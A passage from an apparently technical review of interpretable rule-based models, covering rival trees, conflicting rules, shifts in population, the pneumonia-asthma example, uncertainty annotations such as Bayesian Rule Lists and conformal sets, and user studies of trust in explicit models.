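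Still, many of the rival trees reach their predictions in different ways. In the Monk2 data, the ten best trees varied widely in structure, and good trees started from different questions. In the data on repeat offending, the number of previous offences was very important to some good trees but not to all. In contrast, every good tree for predicting whether drivers would accept a coupon for a bar relied heavily on how often they went to bars, so that explanation doesn't depend on which tree an analyst publishes.

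Refitting a model to different portions of the data is a common check of stability, but it finds very few of these rival models. Xin and colleagues' method took about three seconds to list all 265,000 trees for predicting repeat offending. A standard tree-growing algorithm, run for the same time on random portions of the data, found fewer than 140 of them.

Removing a few cases can change which tree is best, but the new best tree will already have scored close to the best on the full data. Xin and colleagues proved that if a share *k* of the cases is removed, the new best tree's original score was within a relative distance of 2*k*/*s* of the old best score, *s*. If *s* is 0.35 and 1% of the cases are removed, that distance is 0.02/0.35, or about 6%. When they removed 1% of the cases from several data sets, trees that had done well generally still did well.

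The method evaluates every tree on the training data. This shows how little those data determine the choice of tree, but not which of the competing trees will be most accurate on new cases.

### Overlapping and contradictory rules

Rules within a single model can also conflict. In a decision list, the order settles which rule applies, but in an unordered set, a case may meet the conditions of two rules that predict different classes. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, used a logic solver to check whether such a case was possible for each pair of rules with different predictions. About half of these pairs could conflict in rule sets from Orange, a popular data-analysis package, and 99% could in sets from Boomer, which combines the votes of many rules. Boomer's overlaps are intentional, because voting improves accuracy, but a reader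 can't tell from one rule what the whole model will predict.

Siala and colleagues also found rules with unnecessary conditions. They grew decision trees with scikit-learn, a widely used software library, and 175 of these were small enough to check within an hour. All 175 had at least one condition that could be deleted from a rule without changing any prediction. On average, a third of the conditions could each be deleted this way, though deleting one might make another necessary. They also checked trees from a program that searches for the best tree overall. Among those with any unnecessary conditions, the average was 10%.

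The Titanic list contains a similar redundancy. Its third line predicts that the remaining first-class passengers survived, and its last line predicts the same for everyone else. Deleting the third line would not change any predictions. The line matters only if the list also gives probabilities, which differ between the two groups. Without them, a reader might wrongly conclude that first-class passengers have a separate line because their predicted outcome is different.

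An overlap in Siala and colleagues' results means that a conflicting case is logically possible. Their checks excluded impossible values of a single feature, such as an age that is both 17 and over 30, but generally not unrealistic combinations of different features. Some of these conflicts may therefore never occur in practice.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, Bobek and Mozolewski (2026) counted only conflicts that involve actual cases. They studied local rules, which explain individual predictions of a complex model. A program produces each one by finding a simple rule that fits how the model treats similar cases. The rule may be accurate for those cases but wrong for less similar ones, and it usually comes without a description of where it applies. Two people with similar records could therefore receive contradictory rules about the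 same model.

Bobek and Mozolewski generated one rule for each case in six data sets. They counted two rules as contradictory if they predicted different classes and shared at least 1% of the nearby cases that either covered. Their measure of contradiction gives more weight to pairs that share many cases and use the same features. To reduce contradictions, they took the cases on which two rules disagreed, found the single condition that best separated the classes, and added it to the rule that was too general.

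This refinement cut the measured contradiction by only 10.6% on average, ranging from 5.7% on sonar data to 13.5% on measurements of iris flowers. Some reduction was expected, since an extra condition can only remove cases from a rule. Accuracy hardly changed, which is more informative because it means the rules became more consistent without making worse predictions.

The refinement worked much better on data from a coal-cutting machine, where experts had written rules for recognising what the machine was doing. Bobek and Mozolewski left the experts' rules unchanged and narrowed only the learned rules that contradicted them. Contradiction fell by 69%, and the accuracy score rose by 15%. This is a single case, but it suggests that outside knowledge about which rule to believe helps more than comparing learned rules with each other.

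These experiments measure whether explanations agree, not whether they are right. Even if all the local rules agreed, they could still describe a model that is wrong about the world.

### Other populations

A model that predicts repeat offending in one Florida county shows how little a standard test reveals about other places. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best-scoring rule list and proves that no other list built from the same candidate rules has a better score. They applied it to records from Broward County that the news organisation ProPublica had collected. One of the resulting lists predicts who will reoffend within two years:

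```
if aged 18–20 and male                         then yes
else if aged 21–22 with 2–3 previous offences  then yes
else if more than 3 previous offences          then yes
else                                           no
```

Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts. For each part, they learned a list from the other nine and tested it on that part. On average, the lists were right for 66.5% of people and wrong for about one in three. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses answers to more than 130 questions, was right for 66.0%. The difference is much smaller than the variation between the ten tests, so the short lists did about as well as COMPAS.

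The proof that a list is optimal applies only to the records used to learn it. Seven of the ten runs produced the list above or a very similar one. The other three added a rule that predicts "yes" for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three previous offences. A 24-year-old with two previous offences would get "no" from seven of the lists and "yes" from three. Any two runs shared eight-ninths of their training records, so separate samples might have produced larger differences.

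All ten tests used people from Broward County. The results give a reasonable estimate of the list's accuracy for similar people assessed there in the same period, but no evidence of its accuracy in another state or a later decade.

Error rates differed by race within the county, which suggests they could also differ between counties. Among people who did not reoffend, both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly flagged black people more often than white people, and among those who did, both missed white people more often. Angelino and colleagues point out that the black people in the records tended to be younger and had longer criminal histories, averaging 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white people. A list based on age and previous offences will make different errors in a county where these are distributed differently.

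A rule's precision also depends on how common the outcome is. Angelino and colleagues used CORELS to predict whether the New York police would find a weapon on people they stopped and then frisked or searched. The police found one in only 10,885 of 325,800 cases, or 3.3%. For training, Angelino and colleagues resampled the records so that both outcomes were about equally common, but they tested the lists on the original mix. One of the lists reads:

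```
if stopped for a suspicious object     then weapon
else if stopped on public transport    then weapon
else                                   no weapon
```

Some of Angelino and colleagues' lists identified at least half of the people with weapons, and all of them flagged well under a quarter of the cases. Suppose a list flags 20% of cases and catches half of the weapons. It would be right for over 70% of the people it flags in the resampled training data, but for about 8% in the original data. The relationship between the conditions and weapons is the same in both, but weapons are about 15 times as common in the resampled data. Angelino and colleagues judged the lists by the share of weapons found, which does not depend on how common weapons are.

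The broadest evidence on changes of population comes from medicine, though it mostly concerns points scores and statistical formulas rather than rules. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 1,382 models that predict outcomes such as heart attacks and strokes. Of these, 58% had never been tested on patients from outside the original data. For the others, the review collected about 2,000 external tests.

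These tests usually measure how often a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, so Wessler and colleagues measured how much of their score above 0.5 the models lost. The median loss was 11%, equivalent to a drop from 0.77 to 0.74. It was about 4% when the new patients closely resembled the original ones and 17% when they were only distantly related. The models did worse than on the original data in about four-fifths of the tests.

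Part of this loss would probably have occurred even if the population had stayed the same, because some models looked too good on their original data. The smaller loss among similar patients roughly indicates how much, although the comparison involves different models. We also can't tell from the review how the untested models would have done. A model can still rank patients well while estimating every patient's risk at twice its true value. Only about half of the tests checked for this kind of error (calibration), which matters more than ranking to someone who reads "20%" next to a rule.

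### When use changes what a rule means

Even a rule that stays accurate in every new hospital can be dangerous if doctors use it to decide on treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

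In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others. Doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and this treatment lowered their death rate. If a hospital had followed the rule and sent these patients home, they would have lost the care that kept their death rate low.

A made-up example shows why more data would not have helped. Suppose the records include 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, of whom 50 died. The rule "if asthma, then survives" has high coverage and a training precision of 95%. The 95% interval for the risk of death is 3.8% to 6.5%, well below an assumed 11% for all patients. With so many cases and a single simple condition, the low death rate is unlikely to be due to chance. But if 15% of these patients would have died at home, following the rule would cause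 100 additional deaths, a danger that can't be detected from the rule's coverage or interval.

The interval correctly estimates the risk for patients with asthma who receive the usual care, but the hospital needs to know their risk if they stay at home. The records contain little information about this, because doctors sent few such patients home, and those they did send home were probably less ill.

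Retesting the rule would not reveal the problem either. The rule could get excellent results on another sample from the same hospitals, or on records from other hospitals that send patients with asthma to intensive care, because both would show the same low death rate. A randomised trial that sent some of these patients home could show the danger, but it would be unethical.

Doctors recognised the error because the rule was easy to read and contradicted what they knew. The project's most accurate model, a neural network, could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing, so the researchers decided it was too risky to use on patients. This is an important argument for explicit rules, but it depends on the reader's knowledge, since a misleading rule that sounds plausible would be harder to catch.

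The lists for repeat offending have a similar weakness. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are not causal and don't account for how serious different errors are, so they can't be used to make policy. Xin and colleagues describe the outcome in these records as whether someone was arrested within two years of release. A "yes" therefore depends partly on where the police patrol and whom they arrest. If courts used such a list to keep people in custody, they could no longer check it, because nobody can observe whether a person in custody would have been arrested if released.

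## How uncertainty annotations are computed and what each covers

Attaching estimates of certainty to rules goes back at least to MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Physicians wrote its rules and estimated how strongly each piece of evidence supported or weakened a diagnosis. These estimates, called certainty factors, ran from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When two rules supported the same diagnosis with factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them into *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8.

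The formula treats the second rule as independent evidence. If two laboratory tests detect the same protein, the total still rises to 0.8, although the second test adds almost no information. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) showed that much of the model was ordinary probability theory with an assumption of independence. In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) showed that the formulas require evidence to be independent once it is known whether the diagnosis is true, and the chains of rules to form a tree. These conditions rarely hold in practice. Heckerman also found that the original definition of a certainty factor contradicted the formulas for combining them.

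*The Certainty Factor Model*, which Microsoft put online in 2016, traces these faults to a difference between logical and uncertain rules. A logical rule holds whatever else is true, while the strength of an uncertain rule can depend on other facts. For example, a fever suggests an infection, but much less so in someone who was vaccinated the day before. Learned rules get their numbers from data instead of opinion, but the same limit applies. Each percentage describes the cases counted for that rule, and a reader can't combine it with another rule's percentage without knowing how the rules overlap.

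### Counts and percentages

The simplest annotation gives a rule's coverage and training precision. RuleMatrix, the display by Ming and colleagues, shows each rule as a row. A number at the end gives the probability of the predicted class, and a stacked bar gives the probabilities of all classes. On the left, a stream represents the cases that earlier rules have not covered. A band branches off from it to each rule, with a width proportional to the rule's coverage. Users can make a long list easier to read by hiding rules with low coverage or low precision, but the hidden rules still apply, and rules with low coverage tend to be the least reliable on new cases.

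A reader comparing a rule that is right on 3 of 3 cases with one that is right on 95 of 100 has to judge how much the number of cases matters. An algorithm also needs a policy for this when rules in an unordered set conflict. In *Probability Estimation and Aggregation for Rule Learning*, Sulzmann and Fürnkranz gave each case the class of the covering rule with the highest probability. With raw percentages, the 3-of-3 rule wins. With two classes, the Laplace estimate lowers its probability to 80% and the other rule's to 94%, so the other rule wins. Adjusting the probabilities can therefore change the prediction as well as its annotation.

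Sulzmann and Fürnkranz compared raw percentages, the Laplace estimate and three m-estimates on 33 benchmark data sets. Raw percentages generally did poorly, and the m-estimates were among the best methods in most settings. They also tried shrinkage, which blends a rule's percentage with those of the broader rules formed by deleting its conditions one by one from the end. For example, 8% of the adult men in second class on the Titanic survived, and shrinkage would pull this towards the 20% for all adult men, the 21% for all males and the 32% for everyone. Shrinkage usually did worse than the simpler estimates. The comparison measured only how well the probabilities ranked cases, and halving every probability would leave the ranking unchanged, so the results don't show whether rules marked 80% are right 80% of the time.

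### An interval for one fixed rule

An interval shows how much the number of cases matters. Let *θ* be a rule's unknown precision on new cases, and suppose that the rule gets *s* of *n* independent cases right. The probability of this record is proportional to *θ*ˢ(1 − *θ*)ⁿ⁻ˢ. A uniform prior treats all values of *θ* between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before the cases come in. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the record, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior distribution:

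(*n* + 1)! / (*s*! (*n* − *s*)!) × *θ*ˢ(1 − *θ*)ⁿ⁻ˢ

This is a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *n* − *s* + 1. Its mean is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the Laplace estimate, so that estimate and the interval both summarize the same curve. For a rule that is right on eight of ten cases, the curve is 495 *θ*⁸(1 − *θ*)². Its mean is 0.75, and 95% of its area lies between about 0.48 and 0.94. The same 80% record is much more informative when it comes from more cases.

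| Record | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 75% | 48–94% |
| 80 of 100 | 79% | 71–87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 80% | 77–82% |

A rule that has been right in every observed case can also still make errors. A rule with precision *θ* gets ten of ten cases right with probability *θ*¹⁰, which is 5% when *θ* is 0.74. After ten correct cases out of ten, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore 26%, or 24% with the uniform prior. After 100 correct cases out of 100, the bound is about 3%.

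The interval depends on the prior when there are few cases. An m-estimate with *m* = 50 corresponds to a much stronger prior. If the two classes are equally common, it turns eight of ten into a mean of 55% and an interval of roughly 42% to 67%. Each interval is valid under its own assumption about how good a rule is likely to be before anyone tests it.

The derivation also assumes that someone chose the rule before looking at the cases. If a search selects a useless rule with a true precision of 50% because it happened to be right on all ten cases it was tested on, the uniform prior still gives it a 95% interval from 72% to almost 100%. A reader would probably trust this rule more with the interval than without it.

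### Bayesian Rule Lists

Bayesian Rule Lists, the method Letham and colleagues used for the Titanic and stroke lists, applies the same calculation to whole lists. For the stroke data, the algorithm first collected about 2,200 sets of one or two conditions that were common enough in the patients' records. A prior gave some lists a higher probability than others before the algorithm used the outcomes. Letham and colleagues set this prior to favour lists of about three rules with about one condition each.

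The algorithm then scores how well a list fits the data. If a line covers *n* patients, of whom *s* had a stroke, it contributes *s*!(*n* − *s*)!/(*n* + 1)!, which is the probability of that record averaged over all possible stroke rates. A line whose ten patients all had the same outcome contributes 1/11, while a line with five of each outcome contributes 1/2,772. Pointless splits also lower the score. Splitting a line with ten strokes among 20 patients into two lines, each with five strokes among ten patients, roughly halves the score, even before the prior penalises the extra line.

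There are far too many lists to score them all. The algorithm instead moves from list to list by adding, removing or repositioning a rule at random, and accepts or rejects each move so that it visits lists in proportion to their posterior probability. This took 50,000 to 100,000 steps on the stroke data. For publication, Letham and colleagues chose the most probable of the visited lists that had about the average length and number of conditions. One of their five lists gives these risks of a stroke within a year:

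```
if paralysed on one side and over 60         58.9%  (53.8–63.8%)
else if cerebrovascular disorder             47.8%  (44.8–50.7%)
else if transient ischaemic attack           23.8%  (19.5–28.4%)
else if narrowed or blocked carotid artery   15.8%  (12.2–19.6%)
else if altered consciousness and over 60    16.0%  (12.2–20.2%)
else if aged 70 or under                      4.6%  (3.9–5.4%)
else                                          8.7%  (7.9–9.6%)
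```

A cerebrovascular disorder here indicates an earlier stroke, and a transient ischaemic attack is a "mini-stroke". The fourth line applies only if the blockage has not killed any tissue.

The number of patients each line covers can be estimated roughly from the width of its interval. For a rate *p* and an interval that extends *h* on either side, *n* is approximately 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*h*². This gives about 370 patients for the first line, 1,100 for the second and 4,200 for the last. The estimates for all seven lines add up to nearly 10,000, which is consistent with Letham and colleagues' use of four-fifths of the 12,586 patients to learn each list.

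Like those on the Titanic list, these intervals are computed for a fixed list, so they leave out uncertainty about the list itself. Averaging over lists includes it. Suppose three lists have posterior probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and give the same patient risks of 9%, 16% and 5%. The averaged risk is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 16 + 0.2 × 5, or 10.3%. If only the first list were printed, its interval might run from 8% to 10%, and a reader would not know that plausible alternatives put the risk at 5% or 16%.

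Since nobody can read the averaged model, Letham and colleagues suggest predicting with the average and showing a few of the individual lists as example explanations. A doctor would then see at least some of the disagreement among the lists, though the lists would no longer be the exact reason for the prediction.

How much the lists disagree depends on the amount of data. In simulations where a five-rule list had generated the outcomes, the lists the algorithm visited got closer to that list as the number of cases rose from 100 to 5,000. Real strokes don't follow a five-rule list, so more data may not narrow the choice as much. The average also covers only lists built from the candidate conditions, so if the best age cutoff were 73, which isn't a candidate, no list could include it.

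### Checking rules on separate cases

An interval that assumes a fixed rule is valid if it is computed on cases set aside while the rule was learned, because the rule was fixed before it was applied to them. But the interval may be wide, because few of these cases fall under any one rule. If a rule classifies 16 of 20 cases correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 58% to 92%.

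Choosing rules by their test results can also make their precision look too high. Suppose 20 rules each have a true precision of 70%, and an analyst tests each on 20 separate cases and publishes only the one with the highest result. That rule's tested precision will average about 88%. The analyst would need a third set of cases to estimate its true precision without this bias.

Cross-validation rotates the cases used for testing, which makes better use of small data sets. Each rotation can produce a different list, as it did with the lists for repeat offending, so the average accuracy describes the method of learning lists, not any one list. An analyst who then learns a final list from all the data can't simply attach a percentage from the rotations to one of its rules.

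### A second model that predicts errors

The annotations described so far give the same number to every case under a rule. Kim instead trains a second model to predict where the rules will fail, using labelled cases and a record of whether the rules got each one wrong. This model is a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that assumes similar cases behave similarly. It estimates the error rate for any new case and also gives a variance, which is high where the training data had few similar cases.

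Kim tested this on data for locating a device indoors from wireless signals. A standard rule learner was trained only on cases where one signal was strong, and its rule did badly on the full range of signals. The second model learned from 500 cases where another signal was weak. It could accept the rule's prediction, reverse it if the rule was usually wrong on similar cases, or abstain. Its accuracy was about 50% when it could not abstain, about 80% when it abstained on half of the cases, and 90% when it abstained on 60%.

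These gains may be smaller in practice. Some of the 500 cases came from conditions absent from the rule learner's training data, so an analyst could have used them to learn a better rule. The test cases were a random half of the data set and may have included some of those 500. Kim also chose the model's settings partly by looking at maps of its output, and says that the probabilities are beliefs that depend on the prior. Still, the approach can distinguish between two cases under the same rule, which a rule's precision cannot do.

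### Scores, paired probabilities and sets of classes

Doctors often use scoring systems, which add points for each risk factor. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Hanselle, Heid and colleagues, 2024) attaches a probability to each total and checks the factors one at a time, so a doctor can stop as soon as the probability is high or low enough to decide. Calibration adjusts the probabilities to match observed frequencies and keeps a higher score from ever meaning a lower risk.

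Hanselle and colleagues add Clopper–Pearson intervals (the type used for the 26% bound above), which guarantee at least the stated coverage without a prior. Since a list has many possible scores, they widen the intervals so that all of them hold at once with 95% confidence. Each added factor creates more scores and leaves fewer patients with each one. In data on 1,199 patients with chest pain, 135 of whom had coronary heart disease, no interval lay entirely above 50% once the list had six factors. With four factors, no patient had a score of seven, so the interval for that score came entirely from neighbouring scores.

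With only 116 patients in a breast cancer data set, the probabilities themselves also became less accurate as the list grew, even though the model had only a few whole-number weights.

Venn–Abers predictors express uncertainty as a pair of probabilities. The method adds the new case to a set of calibration cases twice, once with each possible class, and computes a probability each time. In the simplest version, a rule that is right on eight of ten calibration cases gets the pair 8/11 and 9/11, or 73% and 82%. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) explains that the calibration guarantee requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee applies to the probability computed with the case's true class, which is unknown in advance.

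*Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023) puts Venn–Abers probability pairs on the leaves of a decision tree and prints them after the rules. A reader could easily mistake them for ordinary intervals. For a rule that was right in eight of ten cases, the interval from a uniform prior was 48% to 94%, about five times as wide as the Venn–Abers pair. Both are correct by their own definitions, but only the wider one shows where the rule's precision probably lies.

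*Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024) uses a similar-looking annotation to show how much a feature contributed to one prediction. The explanation of that prediction contains a calibrated probability with an interval and a set of short rules about the case's features. Each rule has a weight for its feature's contribution, with its own interval. A rule such as "age over 70: +12 points (8 to 15)" therefore does not measure how often people over 70 have the predicted outcome.

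Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes. Suppose a rule list gives each class a probability, and there are 99 calibration cases. The method scores each case as one minus the probability the list gave to its true class, then finds the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.6, a new case's set contains every class with a probability of at least 40%. For an adult man on the Titanic, the set would contain only "died". A woman in third class would get both classes, because their probabilities are 56% and 44%.

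The guarantee depends on the new case resembling the calibration cases. If it does, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true class.

This 90% is an average over all cases. If sets for a broad rule contain the true class for 95% of 800 people, and sets for narrow rules contain it for 70% of 200 people, the overall figure is 90%. The guarantee holds overall, but "90% guaranteed" would mislead someone classified by a narrow rule, for whom the rate is 70%.

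*Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) compared conformal sets with several other kinds of prediction set on 30 data sets. The conformal sets had a coverage target of 90% and contained the true class 95.2% of the time, but they were the largest on average. They came from a small neural network, so the comparison doesn't show how conformal sets would work with a rule list. A rule list with only a few different probabilities would produce many tied scores, which could make its sets larger than necessary.

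Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's own method represents uncertainty by softening the rules' thresholds. It resamples the data many times and finds the best cut in each sample. Suppose five samples give age cuts of 68, 69, 70, 72 and 75. The median is 70, and the typical distance from it is two years. If the method extends the threshold by twice that distance on each side, the condition "aged 70 or under" holds fully up to 66, to a degree of 0.25 at 72, and not at all from 74. A person of 72 then falls partly under this rule and partly under the rule for older people. But Banerjee and McKeague showed that resampling with replacement fails for thresholds of this kind, so the band from 66 to 74 is not a valid confidence interval for the threshold.

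The method treats a partly met condition as a lack of evidence. If a rule applies to degree 0.9 and its cases split 80% to 20%, the method assigns 0.72 to one class, 0.18 to the other and 0.10 to ignorance. The predicted set includes the top class and any class that trails it by no more than the ignorance value, so here it contains only the top class. If the rule applies to degree 0.5, the values are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50, so the set includes both classes and the model abstains.

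The largest version, with an average of 143 rules, named a single class for 74% of cases, and its sets contained the true class 92% of the time. The smallest version, with about six rules, produced sets that contained the true class 87% of the time. Neither rate is guaranteed. The calculation also doesn't directly use the number of training cases, so a rule based on four cases can show as little ignorance as one based on 4,000. As in MYCIN, combining overlapping rules as if they were independent drives the ignorance towards zero. The largest version reduces this problem by combining only the rules at the end points of the tree.

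### Agreement with another model

Some rules describe another model's predictions instead of the world. Anchors, a popular method for explaining single predictions, searches for conditions under which a complex model nearly always gives the same answer. The rule's "precision" is the share of similar cases meeting those conditions that get this answer. A precision of 97% thus means that the model gives the same answer in 97% of these cases, whether or not that answer is correct.

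A rule's agreement with the model can be much higher than its precision against the truth. Suppose the model has two classes and is right for 70% of the people a rule covers, and the rule agrees with the model on 97% of them. The rule's precision against the truth is then between 67% and 73%, depending on whether the disagreements occur where the model is right or wrong. Sampling more cases from the model would give a more exact estimate of the 97% but would not make the rule more accurate.

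A rule may match the model's answers less completely than it appears to. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) found that about 87% of the rules from Anchors were not globally consistent, meaning that some possible case met the rule's conditions but got a different answer from the model. A single exception is enough to fail this test, so these rules could still have high precision.

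RuleMatrix, which also extracts rules from a complex model, uses a symbol to show how often a rule agrees with the model and a separate bar to show how often the model was wrong about the real labels of the cases under that rule. On seven benchmark data sets, the extracted lists agreed with the models on about 87% to 98% of test cases. But the symbol turns green whenever agreement exceeds 80%, so a hurried reader could take green to mean that a rule is accurate, even when the model it copies is often wrong.

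### Which errors each method covers

The table shows which methods cover each of five reasons why a rule may do worse than it seems. "Separate" means that the method covers that reason only if it uses cases that played no part in learning the rules.

| Annotation | Few cases | Selection | Threshold | Rival rules | Changed population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and training precision | Count only | No | No | No | No |
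| Laplace or m-estimate | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Extreme-value correction | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Interval for a fixed rule | Yes | Separate | No | No | No |
| Average over rule lists | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Second model of errors | Yes | Separate | Partly | No | Partly |
| Probabilistic scoring list | Yes | Separate | No | No | No |
| Venn–Abers pair | Partly | Separate | No | No | No |
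| Conformal set | On average | Separate | No | No | No |
| Soft thresholds | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Agreement with another model | No | No | No | No | No |

The intervals printed on the stroke list belong in the fourth row. Letham and colleagues computed them from the training patients, so they do not cover selection. Testing a rule on separate cases shows how much a badly placed threshold lowers its precision on average, but not where the threshold should be.

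No method fully covers a change of population. Kim's second model and the soft thresholds can at most flag unfamiliar cases, and they miss many of them. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez left one class out of the training data and set their model to accept 95% of cases from the known classes, it rejected only 36.5% of cases from the missing class. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would not have caught the rule about pneumonia patients with asthma, because the patients were familiar and only their treatment would have changed.

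### What an annotation can change

If both kinds of error are equally bad, a reader who knows nothing else about the cases should always follow a two-class rule that is right 80% of the time. Adding an interval of 71% to 87%, or even 60% to 95%, doesn't change this.

The probability matters when one error is worse than the other. Let *p* be the risk that a patient has a disease, and let a missed disease be *M* times as harmful as a needless treatment. Leaving the patient untreated has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and treating has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Treatment is better when *p* × *M* is greater than 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* is above 1/(1 + *M*).

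If *M* is 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Suppose a rule predicts "no disease" for 100 patients, each with a 10% risk that the prediction is wrong. Treating none of them misses ten cases, for a total harm of 10 × 19 = 190. Treating all of them means 90 needless treatments, for a total harm of 90. The doctor should therefore treat all 100, even though the rule is right about 90 of them, but could not work this out from the label alone.

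The stroke list shows how much this can matter. With only the likelier outcome on each line, the first would read "stroke" and the other six "no stroke". If a missed stroke were 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, patients on six of the seven lines should get treatment, and only those aged 70 or under with none of the listed conditions should not. Their risk is 4.6%, and its interval of 3.9% to 5.4% includes the 5% threshold, so even that decision is close. (A real calculation would also have to allow for strokes that treatment fails to prevent.)

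Hanselle and colleagues propose using the upper end of the interval for such decisions, as a precaution. Suppose that five of 100 patients with a certain score had the disease, and that *M* is 10, which puts the threshold at 9.1%. The observed risk of 5% is below the threshold, so no one would be treated, but the upper end of a 95% interval is about 11%, so using it would mean treating everyone. Treating everyone has the higher expected loss, because that loss depends only on the average of the plausible risks, about 6% here with a uniform prior. If one unnecessary treatment counts as 1, the expected loss per 100 patients is 94 with treatment and 59 without. The ratio *M* already expresses how much worse a missed disease is, so using the upper end in effect counts some of that concern twice. With the milder 50% interval they used in their tests, the upper end is only about 7%, and the decision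 stays the same as with the observed risk.

On their two smaller data sets, with *M* at 10, their lists treated every patient as ill regardless of features, even with the 50% interval. Logistic regression, which used its estimated probabilities directly, classified some patients as healthy, but it missed too many ill ones and had a higher expected loss.

A rule's precision can also determine whether a second opinion is worth paying for. Suppose an error costs $1,000 and a reliable review costs $150. A case classified by a rule with 80% precision has an expected error cost of $200, so it is worth reviewing. At 90% precision the expected cost falls to $100, and accepting the prediction is cheaper. An interval for the precision is useful here when it spans the break-even point of 85%. If it runs from 71% to 94%, the lender or hospital could review the next few hundred cases, count the errors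 and then decide whether to keep reviewing.

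## Experiments on how people judge explicit models without annotations

One reason to annotate rules is that people may trust bare ones too much. This is hard to test because a rule differs from most other models in several ways at once: it is short, readers can see how it works, and it puts every case firmly in one class. To isolate the effect of firmness, an experiment would need to give two groups the same predictions, with equally short and clear explanations, and vary only how firm the explanations looked. None of the experiments below does this. They test the effects of seeing how a model works, of getting a reason for its advice, and of a rule's length and content. They show that making a model explicit doesn't reliably stop people from following its errors, but they don't show whether firmness is the cause.

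### Seeing how a model works

The largest of these experiments used price formulas, not rules. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices, most of them with the help of a model. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The model was a linear formula that added a fixed amount for each unit of a feature, such as each bathroom. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage, and another used eight features. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The two versions gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from what people could see of the model.

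In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model when it was badly wrong. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom without accounting for how few bedrooms there were, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

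Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, because people who are busy with the numbers in a formula may not notice that an apartment is odd. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who saw the formula could work out the model's high prediction and may then have stuck to it, while the others guessed lower. In the third experiment, participants instead estimated every price before they saw any model, and seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected the model's errors.

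The fourth experiment left out the guessing step, and people who saw the formula still corrected the errors less. Anchoring on their own guesses therefore can't be the whole explanation. The formula made no significant difference among the half of participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Overload would explain this result, but a simpler possible explanation is that people find the formula a persuasive reason for the high price until a warning makes them question it.

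If overload is the cause, a rule with two conditions might do less harm than a formula because it contains fewer numbers, but it could do just as much harm if people are persuaded by having a reason. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that rule lists might give different results.

It is also unclear whether people believed the visible model more. In the first experiment, those who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model's predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than those with the hidden eight-feature version. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and confidence did not differ significantly in the second experiment.

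### Following advice that comes with a rule

In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues tested actual rules. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual, with advice from a fictitious system. One group saw a rule that gave the threshold behind the advice, such as a certain temperature, and the system's advice on the other side of that threshold. Another saw two similar past cases, one from each side of the threshold. A third got no explanation.

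In an experiment with 45 people, the rules slightly improved their understanding of how the system worked. A second experiment tested whether 45 other people followed the system's advice. They first practised on 18 cases, of which the system got 12 right, and learned after each one whether their own decision had been correct. They then decided 30 more cases. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions.

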